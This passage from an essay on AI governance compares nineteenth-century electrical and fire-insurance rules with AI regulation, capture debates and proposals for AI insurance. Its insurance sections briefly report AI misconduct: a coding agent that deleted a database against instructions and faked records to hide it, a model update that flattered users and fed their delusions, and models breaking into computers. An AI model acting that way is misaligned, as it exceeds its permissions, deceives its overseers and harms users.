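Accidents can create an opportunity to pass rules, as when New York cleared its overhead wires after John Feeks died in public. But a rule written after an accident may fit that accident too closely. The insurers of 1881 wrote careful rules about sparks from arc lamps but left out the fuse, which mattered more for incandescent lamps. After a disaster caused by one company's chatbot, legislators could write a strict rule for chatbots and ignore the same fault in agents that run without a conversation.

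Regulation can also help an industry grow. For example, the mill insurers' wiring rules let them go on insuring mills that installed electric light. This is a better example than the usual one, Britain's national grid, which a public board began building in the late 1920s and which let cheap power stations replace many small, expensive ones. The grid was a successful investment in shared equipment, so it provides little evidence about whether safety rules help or hinder an industry.

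*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, draws on the histories of steamboats, food and early motor vehicles to argue that rules for a new technology succeed only if they include technical expertise, centralised oversight and a way to adapt. The electrical record supports the need for expertise, since the London engineers required fuses before the New York insurers did. It gives less support to centralised oversight, because separate bodies wrote the early rules in London, New York and the New England mills, and each could learn from what the others had included. Their disagreements became costly later, when manufacturers were selling across the whole country, and the insurers and engineers then agreed on a single code.

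The article's main example of a rule that could not adapt is S.B. 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It applied to a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and also cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper every year. Analysts at a Washington think tank projected that the cost of 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If it fell by the same proportion each year:

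Yearly fall: 1 − (31 ÷ 155)^(1/5) = 28 percent.

Time until the cost drops below $100 million: about 16 months.

After that, a developer could train a model above the limit on calculations and still escape the law. A state agency could have changed that limit from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. An earlier draft had also covered any model that performed as well as one above the limit on calculations, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected.

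A fuse rating has stayed useful for more than a century because the heat in a wire depends on the current, but an AI model's danger is much more loosely related to the computing power used to train it. One example in the article is a small model trained only on material about building weapons. It could be very dangerous even if training it took no more computing power than OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which needed about 0.3 percent of the bill's limit.

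### Mistaken fears and slow rules

Standards bodies can err by acting on a mistaken fear, but the electrical rule-writers seem to have mostly avoided this. The insurers had no rule about rain or latchkeys, perhaps because such a rule would have annoyed customers without preventing any fires. Some of their rules, such as those requiring wide gaps between wires already fixed in place, were stricter than necessary but addressed a real hazard.

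The EU code of practice is more likely than NIST's supplement to include a mistaken fear, because it admits risks on the basis of argument. If loss of control turned out to be impossible, the companies would have wasted money testing for it. But testing would cost them much less than a ban, and the tests could show that the fear was mistaken. A standards body can therefore reasonably demand less evidence to require a test than to ban a product.

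The more common error with electricity was waiting too long to address a real hazard. Kennelly proposed transformer grounding in 1896, but the national code did not require it until 1913, partly because fire insurers feared it would cause fires and did not pay for electrocutions.

JTC 21 has been slow for other reasons. The Commission wanted the committee's standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and in October CEN and CENELEC agreed to let late drafts skip the final vote if they did well in an earlier one. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Countries need time to agree, and hurrying might produce a bad standard. But when a law depends on a standard, delay can leave the public without protection, even if nobody on the committee doubts the hazard.

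### The charge of regulatory capture

A standards body can also adopt a rule that mainly serves one competitor, as Virginia's legislators might have done if they had passed the bill against high-voltage alternating current. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or part of one, bends regulation to its own advantage. In the United States, accusations of regulatory capture in AI now centre on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

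*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises a law for the most advanced AI that Amodei outlined in November 2026. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to independent audits and admit embedded evaluators. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

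David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small companies that customise models could not. His point about costs holds if the law covers every company. If audits and assessments cost $3 million a year, for example, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on them, and a start-up with $6 million would spend half.

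However, Amodei proposes "frontier" legislation, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, also places its duties on frontier developers. A law with that limit would cost most start-ups nothing. VandeHei and Allen instead reply to Sacks that smaller models are risky too, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. The two replies are hard to combine, because a law that exempts small developers would leave out the downloadable models, and extending it to cover them would bring back most of the cost that worries Sacks.

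Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei for another reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A rule that held every company to the same pace could protect Anthropic's lead. The waiting period might shrink that lead if it applied only to models more powerful than any before them, because the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, but a delay that short does the company little harm and is weak evidence of its motives.

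Other leading companies have also called for limits, but their agreement isn't conclusive, because established companies could all gain from a rule that keeps newcomers out. Edison and Westinghouse were bitter rivals, yet both wrongly called their household current safe.

It is more useful to see which parts of a proposal its author has worked out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a plan OpenAI published in June specified how federal law would override state laws far more fully than how to measure a model's danger, where to set the thresholds, or who would do the assessing. Companies would get relief from state rules at once, before the protection for the public was in place.

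In his campaign against alternating current, Edison used a sound finding about its danger to argue for an excessive ban, which is a reason to judge a hazard separately from the proposed remedy. Sacks may likewise be right that Anthropic would profit from Amodei's plan, but that doesn't affect whether AI models break into other people's computers. Several companies have admitted that their models have done so.

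The cost to small companies also depends on how legislators divide the work of testing. An electrician in 1900 did not have to test his own wire, because he could buy wire that a laboratory had approved. Similarly, a start-up that builds on an audited model could rely on that audit and pay only for a check of its own changes. It would still need that check because retraining a model can remove its safeguards, just as a householder could make a dangerous extension cord out of approved lamp cord.

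## Whether insurers can do for AI what they did for wiring

Unlike most writers of AI standards, an insurer that covers harm from AI loses money when it overlooks a hazard. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a system of AI insurance based on that incentive and cited Underwriters' Laboratories as a precedent. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and maintains the AIUC-1 standard. Several other co-authors work for insurers or brokers that would gain from a larger market.

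### Data, standards, tests and monitoring

Under the proposal, insurers would pool their records of claims, accidents and near misses. American malpractice insurers did this with anaesthetists after premiums rose in the 1970s. They studied confidential claims to learn what had gone wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for cover. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though new equipment probably accounts for some of the improvement.

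Underwriters would also ask whether an applicant's AI agent met a detailed standard, much as fire insurers asked for approved wire. Trout and colleagues argue that such standards save lives, citing a device that cuts the power when it detects arcing in household wiring. Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the national code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 percent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But the code mostly governs new wiring, so many homes still lacked the device in 2019, and other improvements may explain much of the fall.

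Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but last year's losses came from weaker AI agents doing different work. Trout and colleagues propose two kinds of test to make up for this. Performance evaluations run an agent on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to learn how much damage a failure could do. The expected loss is then the amount of use times the chance of failure times the cost of each failure.

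Suppose a shop's agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year. It makes 5 mistakes in 5,000 test runs, and a mistake costs $80 on average:

Expected loss: 200,000 × (5 ÷ 5,000) × $80 = $16,000 a year.

The insurer would adjust this figure for the shop's safeguards, its industry and the risk that many customers claim at once. If it wanted to keep 20 percent of the premium, it would then charge $16,000 ÷ 0.8 = $20,000. Five mistakes are too few to set a precise price, so the right premium could plausibly be anywhere from about $6,500 to $47,000. More test runs would narrow that range cheaply, but could still miss failures in situations nobody tested.

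Nuclear power provides some evidence that insurers can price a risk even when they have few past losses to go on. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government report of the period gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had been roughly right. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, which gives engineers time to understand it.

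AI changes faster than wiring, so insurers would keep checking after selling the policy. They might repeat the tests every quarter, as the mill mutuals repeated their inspections. Later they could get data from the companies that supply the models, such as which model a customer uses, whether the safety filters are on, and how often the customer's agent moves money. This would cost less than sending auditors, but the insurer would depend on the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product.

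### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Most insurers that cover AI losses never decided to. For example, an insurer that covers injuries to a shop's customers under a general liability policy might have to pay if the shop's chatbot gave one of them dangerous advice. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy has no wording about AI. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. That figure can only be approximate, since they also report that many insurers don't know how exposed they are.

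American insurers have responded to AI mainly by excluding it from cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April several of the largest insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions.

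It is harder to tell how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year, but an insurer can attach a filed exclusion to thousands of policies or to none. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do.

In 1881, New York's fire underwriters set conditions for electric light and kept insuring the buildings that met them. With an AI exclusion, a company instead bears its AI losses itself. That gives it a reason to be careful, but it gets no inspector and no list of safe equipment, and the insurer loses its reason to learn which systems are dangerous.

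Some insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover instead. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers moving toward this while American insurers still focus on exclusions. In September the London firm CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy, as McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.

The American market was thinner. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no product from the regulated "admitted" market that replaced the excluded cover. Three months later, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for smaller firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The new AI policies pay at most about $50 million, and Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need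 ten to a hundred times as much.

### Are AI incidents becoming rarer?

Insurers would be more willing to sell cover if AI were becoming safer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to measure whether it is. It built one index of incidents from a public database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and harmful content. It built another of usage from numbers of users, messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending. Both indexes started at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

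Incidents per unit of usage: 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196, a fall of about 80 percent.

The company recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and the ratio fell clearly in 44 of 45 versions. The result doesn't depend on any single source, but it could still be wrong if several sources share a fault. For example, newspapers may report fewer AI failures as AI becomes ordinary. If the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen by 80 percent with no improvement in safety.

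Other faults inflate the incident index, so the true improvement could be larger. A company that searches harder for misuse finds more of it, and its reports include harm it prevented. The only comparison within a single company, however, shows a much smaller improvement than the index does. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend.

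Even if the fall is real, an insurer's losses can grow. The incident index nearly quadrupled in two years, so an insurer that set premiums by customers' size rather than their use of AI could face almost four times as many claims for the same premium. The index also counts a trivial failure and a death equally, and the worst cases seem to be getting worse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

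### One thousand policies and one model

The mill insurers learned quickly because wiring fires were frequent and mostly independent. A loose wire in one mill did not make a fire in the next town more likely. AI failures are less independent, because three companies supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses build on, and a fault in one model can reach all of its customers at once. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made one of its models flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and the company withdrew the update a week later.

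Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies. Each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in any year. The expected loss is the same whether the losses are independent or all happen together:

Independent: 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

All together: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year.

The bad years are very different.

| | Independent losses | All policies fail together |
|---|---|---|
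| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | 0.004% | 99% |
| Loss in a one-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of losing $1 billion in a year | Practically zero | 1% |

Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200 year. If premiums cover the expected $10 million, the insurer with independent losses needs another $9 million, and the other needs $990 million. If investors want a 5 percent return for putting that money at risk, the cost per policy is:

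Independent: $10,000 + (5% × $9 million ÷ 1,000) = $10,450.

All together: $10,000 + (5% × $990 million ÷ 1,000) = $59,500.

The customer would pay almost six times as much for cover against the same average harm. Selling more policies would not help, because each one would add another $1 million to the disaster. The insurer would also learn very little from experience, because it would have a 37 percent chance of going a century without a claim (0.99¹⁰⁰), and its business would look extremely profitable throughout.

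Real AI losses probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each policy has a 0.9 percent chance of failing independently and a 0.1 percent chance of failing along with all the others. The expected loss is still $10 million, and the one-in-200-year loss is only about $18 million. An insurer could pass the regulator's test comfortably and still face a billion-dollar loss once in a thousand years. A claims record would almost certainly not show that danger, so finding it requires somebody to ask what the customers have in common.

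A shared disaster is less likely because many developers keep a second company's model ready in case the first fails, and because AI companies can repair a fault quickly. A backup helps with an outage, but it can't undo bad advice that a faulty model has already given to thousands of people.

Insurers can also exclude losses that begin in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This protects the insurer but leaves customers without cover for a fault they can do little to prevent. The exclusion may also be hard to apply. If an agent gives false information, the adjuster has to work out whether the model invented it or the customer set up the agent badly, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

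### Cyber insurance's weak record

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, gives reason to doubt that insurers would make AI safer. Trout and colleagues concede that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance has improved security. Insurers kept their claims data to themselves for years, and major ones did not form a company to share it until 2021. They relied on yearly questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. Insurers had little power to insist on precautions when they were competing hard for customers. Insurance may even encourage some crime, because a criminal who locks a company's files can demand more if an insurer will pay.

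The paper replies that some cyber insurers do much better than others. At the best quarter of insurers, the share of premiums that went to claims was on average 29 percent lower than across the market. The paper attributes the gap partly to these insurers choosing customers better and helping them with security. But it chose the best quarter by its low claims, so luck alone would have produced a gap. High prices or safer customers could produce one too.

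They also cite a German survey in which losses to insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. This is better evidence, but businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful. A stronger test would follow similar businesses before and after an insurer required a particular precaution.

Existing precautions may also do little against AI failures. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, and the percentage depends heavily on which incidents she includes.

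Early fire insurers had an advantage that cyber insurers lack. Because a local board's members all charged the same rate, an owner with bad wiring could not escape the extra charge by switching to another member. Today American law lets insurers pool claims data, but competition law makes it hard for them to agree on minimum requirements. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to impose the requirements instead. Reinsurers have the power to do this because cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums on to them. But they already had much of that power when the problems in cyber insurance developed, and they did not prevent those problems.

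### Compulsory cover, mutuals and government money

Advocates of AI insurance look to nuclear power as a model for covering disasters too large for ordinary insurers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance. Trout made this argument as an independent researcher, before taking the job at the insurance company.

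A developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if nobody could prove it had been careless. It alone would be liable, which would save victims and insurers from arguing over whom to sue, and the law would cap the amount. Compulsory insurance matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage:

Expected harm to everyone: 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion.

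Expected cost to the developer: 1% × $20 billion = $200 million.

Liability alone would give the developer only a tenth of the incentive it should have. An insurer responsible for the whole $200 billion would charge for the whole risk, and do so before the disaster. The premium would also restrain developers who go ahead because they underestimate the danger.

The difficulty is finding an insurer that can pay. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer virtually no cover for AI disasters above $50 billion. A law that required $200 billion of private cover would therefore amount to a ban, unless the money came from elsewhere.

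AI developers could insure themselves through a mutual they own. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer requires its members to join it. Trout recounts that the inspectors once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing ignored warnings to its board and to the government regulator. Peer pressure might work among AI companies too, since a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all.

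But AI has few developers to share the cost of a loss. If 500 mills split a $50,000 fire loss, each pays $100, whereas five AI companies splitting a $50 billion loss would each pay $10 billion. These fierce competitors would also have to let each other's inspectors see valuable secrets, or find outside inspectors they all trusted.

The government could cover losses that private insurance does not. Trout and colleagues describe the American nuclear scheme as three layers: private insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. By their figures, COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States. If AI helped someone cause an equally costly pandemic, private layers as large as the nuclear ones would cover about 0.14 percent of the losses.

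The government would probably have to help after such a disaster anyway. If it promised the money beforehand, it could demand safety measures and premiums in return. It would have to charge enough, because cheap protection encourages risk-taking. The paper notes evidence of this problem in the federal terrorism insurance programme, which began after the attacks of September 2001 and which the paper calls a straight subsidy.

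The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, many about weapons and treaties. Critics point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect, and develops faster and less predictably. An insurer can visit every reactor but may never learn that somebody has copied a model. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Compulsory insurance, for example, might suit a handful of large developers but would be very hard to enforce on everyone who runs a downloaded model.

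### Which harms insurers would measure

Insurers have good reason to measure losses that their own customers suffer. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a working database after being told to make no changes, then faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. An insurer covering the business that owned the database would want to know how often such agents do this and which safeguards stop them.

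Liability insurance extends that interest to some people who hold no policy. If a chatbot contributes to a user's death and a court orders the company to pay damages, its insurer may have to cover them. But the insurer has no financial reason to reduce losses above the policy's limit. With a $50 million limit, it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $50 million or $50 billion.

Other victims may have nobody to sue. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to defraud pensioners probably has no insurance and little money. Voters misled by a deepfake could hardly prove how much it harmed them. Trout and colleagues say that insurers have no interest in such diffuse harms because people can't sue over them. An insurer might even help hide a harm it has measured, since evidence of a fault can help the victims win in court. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that some insurers have helped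 customers conceal damaging information.

Legislators can give insurers a reason to measure a harm, as they did for deaths at work by passing workers' compensation laws. Trout and colleagues report that American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after these laws had spread, and they credit insurers' safety engineers with part of the improvement. Better machinery also contributed. A law that made AI companies pay for certain injuries to children could give insurers a reason to test whether chatbots cause them. Liability would do much less to protect voters from being misled, because a court would struggle to decide whom to compensate, or how much.
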